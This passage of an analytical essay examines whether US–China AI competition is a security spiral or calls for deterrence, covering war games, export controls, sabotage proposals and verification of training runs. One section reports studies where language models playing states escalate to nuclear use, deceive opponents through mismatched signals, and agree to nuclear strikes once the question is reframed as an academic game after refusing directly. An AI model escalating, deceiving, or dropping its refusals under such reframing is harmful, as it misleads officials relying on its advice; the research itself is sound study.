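Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, also thinks misperception is the main danger, but she concludes that faster development could make the world safer. In her chapter of the same volume, she argues that the worst period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure of their rivals' capabilities and red lines. A quick and visible transition would shorten that period. AGI could then help by forecasting how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. If rivals ran compatible simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move.

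Kreps's argument works only if rivals can see roughly how far each other has progressed, for example through published evaluations or the amount of computing power in use. She admits that this is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may be at a disadvantage. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, who argues in the same volume that racing itself invites disaster, expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, going faster can't shorten the ambiguous period by much.

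Clear information may not calm a state that is falling behind, either. In another set of laboratory experiments, Quek separated two explanations for war. One is that states hide information from each other. The other is that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so its rival may prefer to fight now. The second problem sharply increased conflict, and hiding information made no significant difference when power was shifting. A state that is certain its rival will have superintelligence next year could therefore be more alarmed than one that is unsure.

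### War games with human players

War games let researchers watch people make a series of decisions against opponents who respond. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes one held by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The game was set in a future East Asian confrontation in which the United States, China and other countries had widely deployed AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation during the game. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their machines to signal resolve. The researchers concluded that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones.

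The signaling result is more worrying because it means that a government might delegate a decision to a machine for reasons other than a lack of time. Delegating can make a threat more believable by making it harder to take back. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly found, in experiments on nuclear threats that Payne (2026) discusses in *AI Arms and Influence*, that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. One war game can reveal a path to escalation that planners had not considered, though it cannot show how often this would happen.

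In a larger study, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had teams drawn from 214 national security experts respond to a fictional US–China crisis, then had large language models simulate the teams' decisions. The two sets of responses broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and differed significantly from the experts on individual actions. When the models simulated a discussion among the players, the simulated players agreed with one another far too easily. Telling a model that all the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices.

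The experts faced no real danger and did not have to answer to a frightened public. The comparison is still useful to a government considering asking a language model for advice. It also suggests that researchers cannot replace human players with models and expect the game to play out the same way.

### Language models in the role of states

Several researchers have run simulations in which language models play the states. These are easy to repeat, and researchers can change one condition at a time. They show how a particular model behaves under particular instructions, which would matter if officials relied on that model in a crisis, but they are not evidence of how governments behave. The models were also trained on a great deal of writing about arms races and deterrence, so a spiral in a simulation may reflect that writing and should not be taken as confirmation of the theory.

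The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024). Over 14 simulated days in each run, eight fictional nations, all controlled by the same model, chose from a list of actions ranging from diplomacy to nuclear attack. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no crisis. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

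Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, ran a more elaborate simulation with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The two did not have to match, so a model could deceive its opponent. The rules also included accidents that made some actions more severe than the model had intended.

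At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice only because an accident pushed its chosen action further up the escalation scale. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model conceded, even when losing, though some reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. The deadline was a known final turn, after which a losing player had no chance to recover. It did not reduce the model's time to think, so the escalation resembles the feared effect of shrinking decision time but has a different cause.

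The rules of such games can strongly affect their results. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two fictional nations compete for a resource called "oranium". Only one has nuclear weapons, and it wins if it launches them, because the strike destroys its opponent. The study gives nine models the same history and varies only the language of the prompt, which is a clean test of whether language affects the decision. But the game cannot test deterrence, because the other nation cannot retaliate. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the choice as a move in an academic game. A model's willingness to launch in a simulation may therefore be a poor guide to how it would respond if an official asked it directly.

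## The US–China record: a spiral or a case for deterrence?

Models and simulations can only suggest how governments might compete over AI. The United States and China have been making actual decisions for several years, though writers disagree about what to call the result.

### Is it an arms race?

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argues that AI competition is not an arms race. It uses political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which two rivals are in an arms race only if their competition makes military spending grow abnormally fast. Defense budgets have historically grown 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent. Bloomberg Government counted about $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget of over $700 billion. For AI alone to raise that budget by 10 percent, the Pentagon would have had to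 spend another $70 billion on it in one year, fourteen times what it was spending on AI research.

Those figures are old. Companies spend much more on AI, but that doesn't change the answer, because most of that money isn't spent on weapons.

Scharre thought "security dilemma" a better description. If one military lets machines make decisions to react faster, its rival has to do the same to keep up. Neither gains an advantage, and both lose some control over the fighting. He also feared that militaries would skip tests to field AI first, and pointed to the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the program's manager blamed a funding deadline, so in that case the pressure came from the budget rather than a foreign rival.

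Other critics say that talk of a race is mainly a way to block regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but never became law. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would lose to China without it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the talk of a race to technology executives. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, for example, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War."

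An interested party can still be right, and the companies' interests differ. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and plays down the idea of a decisive race. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use those chips and wants the sales stopped, but it also supports regulation. Abiri's stronger argument, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is that deregulation is unlikely to secure a lasting lead. The measured performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and a lead that short does not justify giving up safeguards.

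### Moves and replies since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A few weeks earlier, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and the department restricted those too in October 2023.

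China replied with controls on raw materials. In July 2023 it announced export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. On December 2, 2024, the United States added restrictions on advanced memory chips, and the next day China banned exports of both metals to American buyers. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, and within three weeks the two governments had agreed to suspend both measures for a year. China's controls were plainly reactions. The timing is close, and Chinese officials complained about the American measures when they explained their own. The suspension shows that the two governments can reverse a step when each gives up something specific.

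China's drive for self-sufficiency is harder to classify. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and launched its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan the following year, long before the chip controls. The controls gave Chinese companies that had preferred Nvidia's products a new reason to buy domestic ones, but relaxing them did not reverse this effect. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions, and a year later Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) still described Beijing as trying to forgo American chips. This behavior is consistent with either fear of another cutoff or a desire to dominate the industry.

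The clearest American call to race came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. There was no public evidence of a comparable Chinese program, so the commission was responding to the fear of a future one.

The latest dispute is over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic cited unauthorized distillation by Chinese rivals as a reason for tighter chip controls. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended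 the practice as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though it can break the terms under which American companies sell access to their models. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to copy a better product cheaply. That reason explains the practice without a security dilemma, even though chip controls strengthen it because distillation saves computing power.

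In November the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. Chinese developers had been renting American chips in data centers outside China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule requires a license for chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials feared buyers would divert chips.

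### Insecure, greedy or both?

The right response to this record depends on what China wants. Glaser's *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024) begins with the standard advice to deter a greedy state and be more careful with an insecure one, then objects that many states are both. Such a state will push for more even when it is certain its rival wants only security, and it will push harder if it is afraid. Restraint may tempt it to push for more, but a stronger deterrent may frighten it and make it harder to deter.

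Glaser considered the security dilemma between the American and Chinese homelands mild, because an ocean separates them and each country can keep nuclear forces that would survive an attack. Taiwan is different because China regards unification as a matter of its own security. Even purely defensive weapons on the island look threatening to Beijing, since they might encourage Taiwan to declare independence. Glaser concluded that the conflict over Taiwan is, strictly speaking, a dispute over the political status quo, which the security dilemma makes worse. *Scared Strait* (Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher, 2024) denies that China, Taiwan and the United States are in a security dilemma, though it agrees that deterrence needs assurances as well as threats.

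AI makes both parts of this situation worse. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, which raises the stakes there. And if leaders came to believe that AI could find and destroy nuclear forces, they would also see their homelands as less safe.

Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers fear the better explanation. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), Xiao finds the main features of Herz's dilemma in the AI rivalry. In Xiao's account, Americans saw China's industrial programs as a challenge to their leadership and responded with export controls. China took the controls as an attempt to contain it and preserve American hegemony.

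Glaser's example of the Obama administration moving more forces to East Asia makes that reaction easier to understand. China thought the forces already there were enough for their stated purposes, so it took the increase as hostile. The United States likewise had a large lead in computing power when it tightened its chip controls. Xiao describes how the controls look from China, but a greedy government would describe them in the same way.

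Rendall and colleagues look at what China is doing and see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also find that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." They worry that the story could come true if it leads Beijing to conclude that it has to race.

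Public evidence cannot rule out a secret program. Some Chinese companies are also openly ambitious, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke in September 2025 of building superintelligence. But companies can have such aims without a state program. If Rendall and colleagues are right, the spiral is at an early stage and has led to restrictions and a push for self-reliance, but not yet to a Chinese rush to build superintelligence.

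### The case for keeping a lead

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, draws a different lesson in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, 2026, arguing that the AI industry must slow itself down. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Amodei also wanted Washington to stop China from buying advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, smuggling them in, or using them remotely in foreign data centers. If self-improving AI would give the leader a decisive advantage, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, and chip controls could slow China without its consent.

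Strictly speaking, restricting China's access to chips is denial rather than deterrence, because it takes away a capability instead of threatening punishment. It rests on the same assumption as the deterrence model, that a concession can strengthen a dangerous rival. It also has the advantage that policymakers don't need to judge China's motives, since having fewer chips would slow China whether it acts out of fear or greed.

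The drawback is the one the spiral model predicts. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script. That reply proves little, since a greedy state would also object to losing its chip supply. The more important question is whether the controls push China to make better chips of its own. Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030:

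| | China expands chip production slowly | China expands chip production quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **The US lets Chinese firms rent computing power through American cloud companies** | 5 times | 3 times |
| **The US enforces strict controls on chips and remote access** | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead whether China's production expands slowly or quickly. But if the controls themselves turn a slow expansion into a fast one, the US lead in 2030 would be fivefold with or without them, and the United States would have lost sales and provoked greater hostility. Jensen Huang of Nvidia warns of this outcome. However, Beijing's efforts began before the controls and continued when Washington relaxed them, which suggests that much of the expansion would happen anyway. If the decisive period is close, the lead in an earlier year may also matter more than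 the lead in 2030. Rhodium estimated that strict enforcement would double the 2027 lead, from sixfold to twelvefold.

Salib would use the same leverage for a different purpose. He wants the United States to be ready to throttle trade to push China into a deal that slows AI development in both countries. An insecure state could more easily accept pressure that ends when it agrees to mutual limits than controls it expects to last no matter what it does. But it would be hard to convince that state that the pressure would end.

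### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more literal form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper, which also warns about the dangers of racing, appeared two months after Wang's "AI War" advertisement. Under the proposal, if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centers. The threat would deter every state from trying. The idea borrows from nuclear deterrence and likewise requires no trust. It could restrain a greedy state and also reassure an insecure one, which would know that its rival could not suddenly pull ahead.

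The main objection is that the threat may not be believable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They concede that this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. President Kennedy, after all, risked nuclear war in 1962 over missiles in Cuba.

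The plan is demanding. Suppose, for example, that a state values winning at 10 and being sabotaged at −5. It will be deterred only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to stop it. To stop it, the rival must notice the project in time, be willing to act and succeed. If each of these has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 51 percent, and the state goes ahead. At 90 percent each, the combined chance is about 73 percent, which is enough to deter it.

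Raising the odds of disabling a data center could bring back the security dilemma. A state that wants to be sure of success has to break into the data center's systems beforehand, and an owner who discovers the break-in can't tell whether it is a precaution or the start of an attack.

### What inspectors could check

A verified agreement would avoid some of these dangers, but AI is unusually hard to inspect. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that the difficulty depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Battleships were easy to tell from freighters, so the naval treaties between the world wars could do without inspectors. A nuclear plant's purpose is hard to judge from outside, but nuclear plants are separate from most other industry, so inspectors can enter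 one without learning much about the rest of the country.

AI is difficult on both counts. The same data center may serve a chatbot, a drug company and an intelligence agency, and anyone who looked closely enough to tell them apart would learn secrets about all three. Satellites posed a similar problem in the Cold War. When the United States sought a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the Space Shuttle, and the talks failed.

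In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing power. Both could continue developing AI, but neither would be taken by surprise. Verifying such an agreement looks partly feasible. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and the buildings are visible in satellite images. Operators could keep tamper-evident logs, and chips might one day use cryptography to show how much computation they had done without revealing what it was.

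Monitors would have more trouble with a run split among many companies or countries. They would also be measuring computing power, although what the AI can do is what matters. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run at one-ninth of the limit would produce a model as capable as one that had once required the full limit. Models can also gain abilities by using more computing power after training, which a limit on training would miss. If inspectors discovered a forbidden run only after someone had copied the finished model, the discovery would come too late to serve as a warning.

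Better monitoring technology may not help. Daley points out that AI tools that can find a hidden training run could also infer a laboratory's schedule or a country's spare capacity from routine compliance data. The inspected state would then share less data. That would raise doubts about its compliance and give opponents of the deal grounds to demand more intrusive checks. He suggests that the two countries start testing monitoring methods together now, before they negotiate limits, to learn what each method can detect and what sensitive information it reveals.

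Technical tests cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but no scientist had derived either number. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Daley also concedes that a country expecting a large and lasting lead would have little reason to give warning of anything, so his agreement is for rivals who both doubt that they could stay ahead.

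### What the two governments have promised

So far the two governments have exchanged assurances that require no verification. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its own published account of the meeting, but it is not a treaty. Outsiders would struggle to verify it, since a system that keeps humans in control might differ from one that doesn't by only a few lines of software. Xiao calls it a valuable precedent because it shows that rivals can agree on matters of survival. It is weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because even a greedy state has good reason not to let a machine start a nuclear war.

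Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could be useful even between enemies. If one country's AI agents broke into the other's networks by accident, a prompt explanation might prevent retaliation. But the channel helps only if both governments respond when contacted, and China has refused contact before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

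Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. The only written assurances on human control are therefore the 2024 sentence about nuclear weapons and the broad phrase in China's account.

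The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow Chinese AI have impeded work on an international safety framework. The Shenzhen meeting is a partial counterexample. The Commerce Department bureau that runs the chip controls announced its rule on remote access (BIS 2026) only days before Trump left for the meeting, and the talks still went ahead. But neither side offered a costly concession of the kind Kydd thought could build trust. The closest was Trump's earlier decision to allow H200 sales, but he asked for a quarter of the revenue, so Beijing had reason to see it as a commercial deal.
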